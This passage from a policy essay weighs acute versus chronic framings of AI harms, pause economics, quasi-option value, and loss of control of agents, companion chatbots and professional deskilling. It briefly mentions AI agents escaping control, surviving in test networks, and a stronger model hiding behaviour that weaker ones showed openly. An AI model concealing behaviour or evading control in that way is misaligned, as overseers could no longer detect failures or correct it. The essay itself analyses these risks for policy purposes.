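The attack on Hugging Face came between the June and September polls, but their questions differed, so comparing them cannot show whether the attack changed anyone's mind. Support for a halt was already 64% in autumn 2025, which suggests that any change was modest. Two of these polls came from groups that campaign on AI. In an independent Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, which supports the polls' general finding. There is much stronger evidence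 that offering a milder alternative affects support for particular policies than that emergency language does.

### From declarations to laws

Governments sometimes declare an emergency. Darebin, a council in Melbourne, declared a climate emergency in 2016, and more than 2,000 local governments around the world have since done the same. Candice Howarth, Matthew Lane and Sam Fankhauser examined British councils in 2021 and described a "gap between rhetoric and action". Many councils had set ambitious targets without the money or legal powers to meet them.

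National declarations also have a mixed record. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline the next day. Britain's House of Commons declared one on 1 May 2019, and within two months the country had a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. But ministers had asked their official advisers about such a target in October 2018, so the declaration may only have helped a plan already under consideration. Councils that declared emergencies were probably more supportive of climate policy beforehand. A fair test would compare councils that narrowly passed a declaration with ones that narrowly rejected it.

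Lawmaking on AI gives little support to the distraction claim. California adopted SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, within about two weeks of each other in autumn 2025. California's example doesn't settle the question, because another legislature might have time for only one such law.

Public support for a halt also does not guarantee one. In the same month that 68% of voters backed the plan to pause AI, the White House chose a voluntary accord. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that average citizens' views had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The post argues that voters matter more once an issue becomes prominent enough to decide elections.

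The post's main example is Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of content about self-harm on social media. Her father's campaign drew attention to how platforms promote such content, and Parliament passed the broad Online Safety Act in 2023. Her death was sudden, but the Act also covers gradual harm to children who survive. Trippenbach and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect with AI. American searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers reported on suicides after chatbot use.

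## Which evidence should decide between the framings

Whether AI is an acute or a chronic danger depends on the harm. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers and a surgeon losing a skill by relying on AI are both AI harms, but evidence about one is almost no help in judging the other. A legislator can therefore take one harm at a time and ask six questions about it.

| Question | Answer that favours the acute framing | Answer that favours the chronic framing | Data needed |
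|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the latency? | Hours or days | Months or years | Dates of exposure, harm and detection, recorded separately |
| Can anyone reverse the damage? | No, and one event could cause it | Yes, or it becomes permanent only as it builds up | How well people and systems recover once exposure stops |
| How large can a single event be? | Large enough to overwhelm normal services | Small, with the total made up of many cases | Deaths and costs per incident; tests of what AI systems could do |
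| Do small failures come before large ones? | Not reliably | Yes, and people notice them | Near misses, and whether one model's failures predict the next one's |
| Can institutions respond faster than the harm grows? | No | Yes | Growth of the harm; time from first report to working rule |
| Would a halt reduce the harm or only postpone it? | Reduce it | Postpone it, or leave the harmful products in use | What safety work achieves during a halt; what users switch to |

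Hill's nine viewpoints help researchers judge whether an exposure causes harm at all. These six questions are for a harm that people already have some reason to expect. The answers may conflict, and giving them equal weight would be a mistake. For example, if a single event could kill millions of people without warning, it matters little that people have recovered from smaller ones.

### Latency and reversibility

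Long latency favours the chronic framing, but it does not make delay safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of using a product causes 1,000 deaths 20 years later, and that researchers need five years from the first deaths to prove the link. By then, people have used the product for 25 years and about 5,000 have died. Even an immediate ban would not prevent another 20,000 deaths from past use.

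An early sign of damage would help more than faster statistics on deaths. If researchers could detect the damage after five years of use and prove the link five years later, the total would be 10,000. Lead levels in children's blood and milk teeth eventually gave researchers such a sign. For chatbots, an equivalent might be how often a teenager sees friends.

Reversibility is harder to define. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can go back in time. He separates two more useful meanings, the loss of flexibility to choose differently later and the loss of something unique in kind. A company that publishes a model for anyone to copy gives up flexibility even if nobody is hurt. A chatbot company can fix its product the day after a child's death, but nothing can make up for the death.

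The two meanings support different policies. Lost flexibility is a reason to delay a release, while a unique loss is a reason to protect the people who might suffer it. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein describes a precautionary principle under which people pay a premium to keep things as they are while they gather information. The size of a reasonable premium depends on what they expect to learn.

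### Rare disasters and steady losses

Average annual deaths may not show how many people a single event could kill. Two hypothetical AI systems could both cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, one through a 1% annual chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people and the other by killing 1,000 people every year. The first system has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of causing no accident in ten years, so after a decade the official record would most likely show no deaths from it and 10,000 from the other.

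Ten years without an accident would be weak evidence of safety. Someone who began by thinking that a 1% annual risk and no risk were equally likely should still think there is about a 47% chance that the risk exists. Governments therefore cannot rely on accident records to judge the risk of rare disasters. They need tests of what a system can do, reports of near misses, and analysis of how an accident could spread.

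The two systems have the same average but may not be equally bad. A country could recover each year from 1,000 deaths but might not recover from 100,000 at once, especially if they included most of the people who run its hospitals or power grid. But the steady deaths are certain, and officials can check whether a rule reduces them. Small events can also add up to something larger, as Kasirzadeh argues, though nobody knows where the threshold would be.

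### Warnings and response times

If small failures reliably came before large ones, governments could learn from them and tighten the rules gradually, even for a sudden harm. Researchers need to know whether the failures of one generation of models predict those of the next, which a count of small failures cannot show. They could ask forecasters to study incidents from one spring's models and write down how they expect the autumn's models to fail, then compare those predictions with what happens. Failures that the forecasters did not expect would favour the acute framing. Even good forecasts would have limits, because a stronger model might learn to hide behaviour that weaker ones showed openly.

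To judge whether institutions can keep up with a harm, officials need to know how fast the harm grows and how long it takes to get from a first report to a working rule. Suppose a law takes three years. A harm that doubles every six months would grow 64-fold in that time, while one that doubles every six years would grow by about 41%. The same legislature can therefore be quick enough for one harm and far too slow for another.

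Companies can act faster than legislatures. OpenAI paused work on its Astra model within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. A government that wants to rely on such decisions has to know about the problem too, but Australia's government did not hear about the Medicare breach for almost three months.

### Reducing a risk or postponing it

A pause can prevent a disaster or only delay it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pause costs $50 billion and might prevent a loss of $1 trillion. It is worth the money only if it cuts the chance of the loss by more than five percentage points, because 5% of $1 trillion is $50 billion. A cut from 20% to 14% would be enough, but a cut to 16% would not. If the pause merely delayed a 20% chance of the loss by a year, the benefit would be about $8 billion at a discount rate of 4%.

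In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) explains why a pause may raise or lower total risk. He separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. A pause temporarily stops the second danger but not the first, because existing models remain in use. Spreading the same progress over more months also adds to the first danger. Slower development therefore makes people safer mainly if researchers use the time to learn how to protect them from later models.

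Gan illustrates this with a scenario in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project's judgement. A company instead spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats its planned development while putting all its spare computing power into safety. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as he expects. The company's customers would get nothing for two and a half years.

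If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. In the same scenario, reserving most computing power for customers and safety work would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the dangerous period would last longer. A year's pause at the start would lower the chance by 4.7 points, since the company would have more chips afterwards and would spend less time at each later level of danger. A pause starting after about the thirteenth month would raise the chance. The benefit of the early pause depends on Gan's assumption that faster progress after a pause does not make each advance more dangerous. If rapid catching up is especially risky, even the early pause could do harm.

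The most important number in this analysis is how much danger a month of safety research removes, and nobody has measured it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) sets this number by assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, so its results cannot be evidence that a pause would have that effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a similar limitation. In its model, a leading developer that pauses alone loses its lead after about 12 months, but that catch-up time is one of the targets used to calibrate the model.

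Researchers could get better data by applying the same safety method to several generations of models and measuring how much it reduced unauthorised behaviour in each. The case for a pause devoted to safety research would be much stronger if the method kept working on more capable models. If researchers had to start again with each new model, a pause would mostly postpone the danger.

On some views, a pause might do more harm than good even if it reduced risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who could die before the benefits arrive if the delay is long. For many of the settings he models, he recommends developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Someone who also cared about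 future generations would lose less by waiting and could prefer a much longer pause.

### The value of keeping options open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar choice, whether to allow development that would permanently change a natural area. If people can learn more about the consequences by waiting, preserving the area has an extra benefit, because it lets them use what they learn. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value.

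Publishing a model that anyone can copy is a comparable choice, since nobody can recall every copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication would bring $10 billion in benefits in the first year, followed by a 60% chance of a further $100 billion in benefits and a 40% chance of $80 billion in damage. The average later outcome is a gain of $28 billion, so publishing now is worth $38 billion on average.

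If the company waits a year and learns which outcome is coming, it can choose to publish only if the outcome is good. Waiting is then worth 60% of $100 billion, or $60 billion, even though the company loses the first year's benefits. Without any new information, waiting would be worth only $28 billion. The $32 billion difference is the quasi-option value. It equals the expected damage the company can now avoid, which is 40% of $80 billion.

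Irreversibility alone does not show that the company should wait. If the first year's benefits were $40 billion, publishing now would be worth $68 billion and the company should go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that the original argument allowed for this. Ignoring the chance to learn makes immediate development look better than it is, but development may still be the right choice.

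The argument depends on information arriving whether or not anyone develops the land or uses AI. If people can learn only by going ahead, the case for some development or use becomes stronger. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out how much is there. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without anyone cutting the forest down.

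Even when learning requires development, a small amount may be enough. A company doesn't need to drill an entire oil field to test it, and a chatbot company may not need to test a feature on millions of children. The most useful question for someone who wants either a full release or a complete halt is often how much development is needed to learn.

Policies can be irreversible too, as the OECD notes in its account of quasi-option value. If a country's pause allowed a rival to gain a permanent lead, ending the pause would not restore the earlier position. The value of waiting also depends on people's preferences. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) found that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

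### Learning by waiting or by using AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea of irreversible harm to AI. In its model, many sectors of the economy can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others gradually.

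In their illustration, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not give it up. If the technology raised growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption would ideally take about 40 years. If it raised growth to 3.8%, adoption would ideally take almost 60. The more useful technology spreads more slowly because its damage grows with its capabilities, and because a short delay matters less when future benefits are so large.

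These dates depend on numbers that Acemoglu and Lensman chose for illustration, and on three assumptions that may fail:

- **People learn with time, however few use the technology.** If they learn mainly through use, some early adoption becomes more valuable.
- **The damage would exceed the technology's output.** If it would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.
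- **Regulators cannot prevent misuse.** If they can, faster adoption may be best.

In the model, each year without a disaster also lowers the probability that one is coming. With the model's numbers, ten such years would lower it from 20% to about 13%. That inference would be wrong for a harm with a latency of 20 years, because people would see ten quiet years whether or not the harm was coming.

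Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite about learning, that harm comes to light only through real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings $1 billion in benefits a year but has a 60% chance of also doing $2 billion in damage a year. On average, a year of use loses $0.2 billion. If a country learns in the first year whether AI is harmful, and stops using it if so, the second year brings an average gain of $0.4 billion. Adopting AI now is therefore worth $0.2 billion over the two years, even though it is probably harmful.

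If the country could not stop, it would instead lose $0.4 billion on average over the two years. Gans compares how much early adoption would be best with and without a chance to learn.

| How people learn about the harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Faster adoption | Slower if they expect AI to do more good than harm; otherwise faster or unchanged |
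| In a laboratory, or as time passes | No change | Slower if they expect AI to do more good than harm; otherwise unchanged |

Gans's argument for faster adoption depends on harm appearing soon after people start using the technology. If harm takes 20 years to appear, the first year of use exposes more people without revealing anything about it. Gans also finds that, when people learn through use and can reverse adoption, making a potential harm less damaging reduces the value of learning about it early. Better treatment for people dependent on chatbots, for example, would weaken the case for using wide adoption as an experiment.

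In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning through both use and waiting. They recommend that regulators cap how much a firm can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as they learn. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result even if regulators don't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. It is also the only such policy that regulators would have no reason to abandon later. The proof assumes that firms are more willing to take risks than society is, that nobody can reverse the scaling, and that regulators can enforce the cap.

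In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and researchers had learned a great deal from them. What researchers learned is a good reason for this view, but the lack of harm is a weaker one, since a dangerous gamble can also turn out well. The limited damage from the attack on Hugging Face the following month does not settle the question.

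### Three harms compared

The six questions give different answers for loss of control of AI agents, dependence on companion chatbots and loss of professional skill.

| Question | Loss of control of agents | Dependence on companions | Loss of professional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Hours or days, but sometimes months to detect | Weeks for attachment; unknown for social development | Perhaps months for experienced staff; years for trainees |
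| Reversibility | Good for known break-ins; doubtful for a system that spreads or seizes control | Companies can change the product, but children cannot regain lost years | Probably good with practice, while people remain who can teach the skill |
| Size of one event | Small so far; possibly enormous | Usually one person, but one update can reach millions | Usually one patient or project; larger if a shared system fails |
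| Earlier small failures | Yes so far, but perhaps not for stronger systems | Yes | Yes, if employers test staff without AI |
| Speed of institutions | Probably too slow | New laws, but most teenagers are already users | Fast enough if employers measure skill |
| Effect of a halt | Depends on what safety research achieves | Limits on products would help more than a halt in training | Regular practice would help more than a halt in training |

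The evidence on agents favours the acute framing, mainly because a single event could do a lot of harm and agents are improving quickly. They became much better at hacking within months in 2026, while the next state or national law may take years.

Researchers can learn a lot about this danger in simulated networks without releasing a model. However, the attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so this research is safe only if the laboratory is secure. If researchers expect AI to do more good than harm but could not reverse a loss of control, Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's model both support going more slowly. The case for treating the danger as an emergency would weaken if human defenders repeatedly removed agents within hours, even as the agents improved. Evidence that safety methods developed on one model kept working on the next would strengthen the case for a pause in particular.

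Dependence on companion chatbots is mainly a chronic harm. Laboratory tests cannot show what years of use do to a child's friendships, so this harm seems to fit Gans's argument for learning through use. But many children already use chatbots, so researchers need to follow those children for longer, not bring in new users.

The harm may take years to appear, and children cannot easily make up lost years. Both facts support adopting age limits and design rules on less than full proof until follow-up studies have results. Lawmakers could relax the rules if heavy users kept as many friends over several years as similar children who used the products less. Some failures would still need an emergency response. If an update made a chatbot encourage suicidal users, the company would have to withdraw it within hours, so a regulator needs the power to order a recall even for a product whose main harm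 is slow.

Loss of professional skill is the clearest case for incremental regulation. Hospitals can test their doctors without AI every year and give more practice to those whose results fall. This would have few drawbacks compared with banning a tool that may help patients, and hospitals would learn quickly whether the extra practice worked. The chronic framing would fit less well if a shared AI system failed during a crisis and many hospitals discovered the loss of skill on the same day. Hospitals could detect it beforehand by switching the system off for short, planned periods.

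The slower danger is that a profession could lose the people who know how to work without AI. If careers last 30 years and doctors retire at a steady rate, about a third of those who trained without AI will leave each decade. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly worry that secondary schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. Medical schools could preserve the choice to stop using AI by continuing to teach and examine essential skills without it.

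### Preparing to act before the evidence is complete

Governments can also prepare for dangers they are not yet ready to regulate. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the knowledge, staff and legal powers to act later. Their case has four assumptions:

1. AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years.
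2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. Their military uses will eventually require some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Winter and Bullock would require companies to report risks to the government, publish information that is less sensitive, and accept independent audits. They also propose protecting whistleblowers, funding government testing, helping companies stop foreign spies from stealing models, and creating a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies. Regulators could write "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition is met.

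They argue that such rules have to be easy to update. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have lowered the threshold much faster than legislators could have passed another bill.

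This approach is based on the value of keeping options open, but it preserves the government's choices instead of delaying the technology. Winter and Bullock say the measures would place very little burden on companies. Under an abandoned federal reporting rule, for example, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months. They therefore think people who want a pause should support these measures too, while continuing to campaign for more.

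The essay's largest weakness is that it has no clear test for when governments should stop preparing and act. Bullock (2026) restated the proposal in the newsletter AI Frontiers in July, and a reader commented there that deciding when to use the option was "the harder problem". If-then rules could help, but only if someone sets the conditions in advance. For instance, a government might decide that a company must stop training a model if its agents survive for a week in a test network with active defenders.

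Speed is another difficulty, because Winter and Bullock think governments need years to build capacity, while Amodei expected a much more dangerous swarm of agents within six to twelve months. If he is right, a government that starts now may not be ready in time. Winter and Bullock also leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them, a serious concern for which they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an example. But a government without such powers could discover a danger and have no legal way to stop it quickly.

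Their argument for public spending is also too broad. They say governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the cost. The same reasoning could justify almost any measure, including the pause they oppose. They avoid this conclusion by treating lost innovation as a serious loss and public spending as a minor one. A finance minister choosing between ten such measures would still need some estimate of how much each one helps.

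The proposal suits loss of control better than slow harm. Keeping the option to act later is valuable if the danger lies ahead, but if exposure has already begun, each year of waiting may lock in more damage. The reports and tests that Winter and Bullock want would reveal little about users, as would most of Casper and colleagues' process rules. Regular surveys in schools and hospitals could provide that information, and they are most useful if they start before everyone has changed how they live and work.
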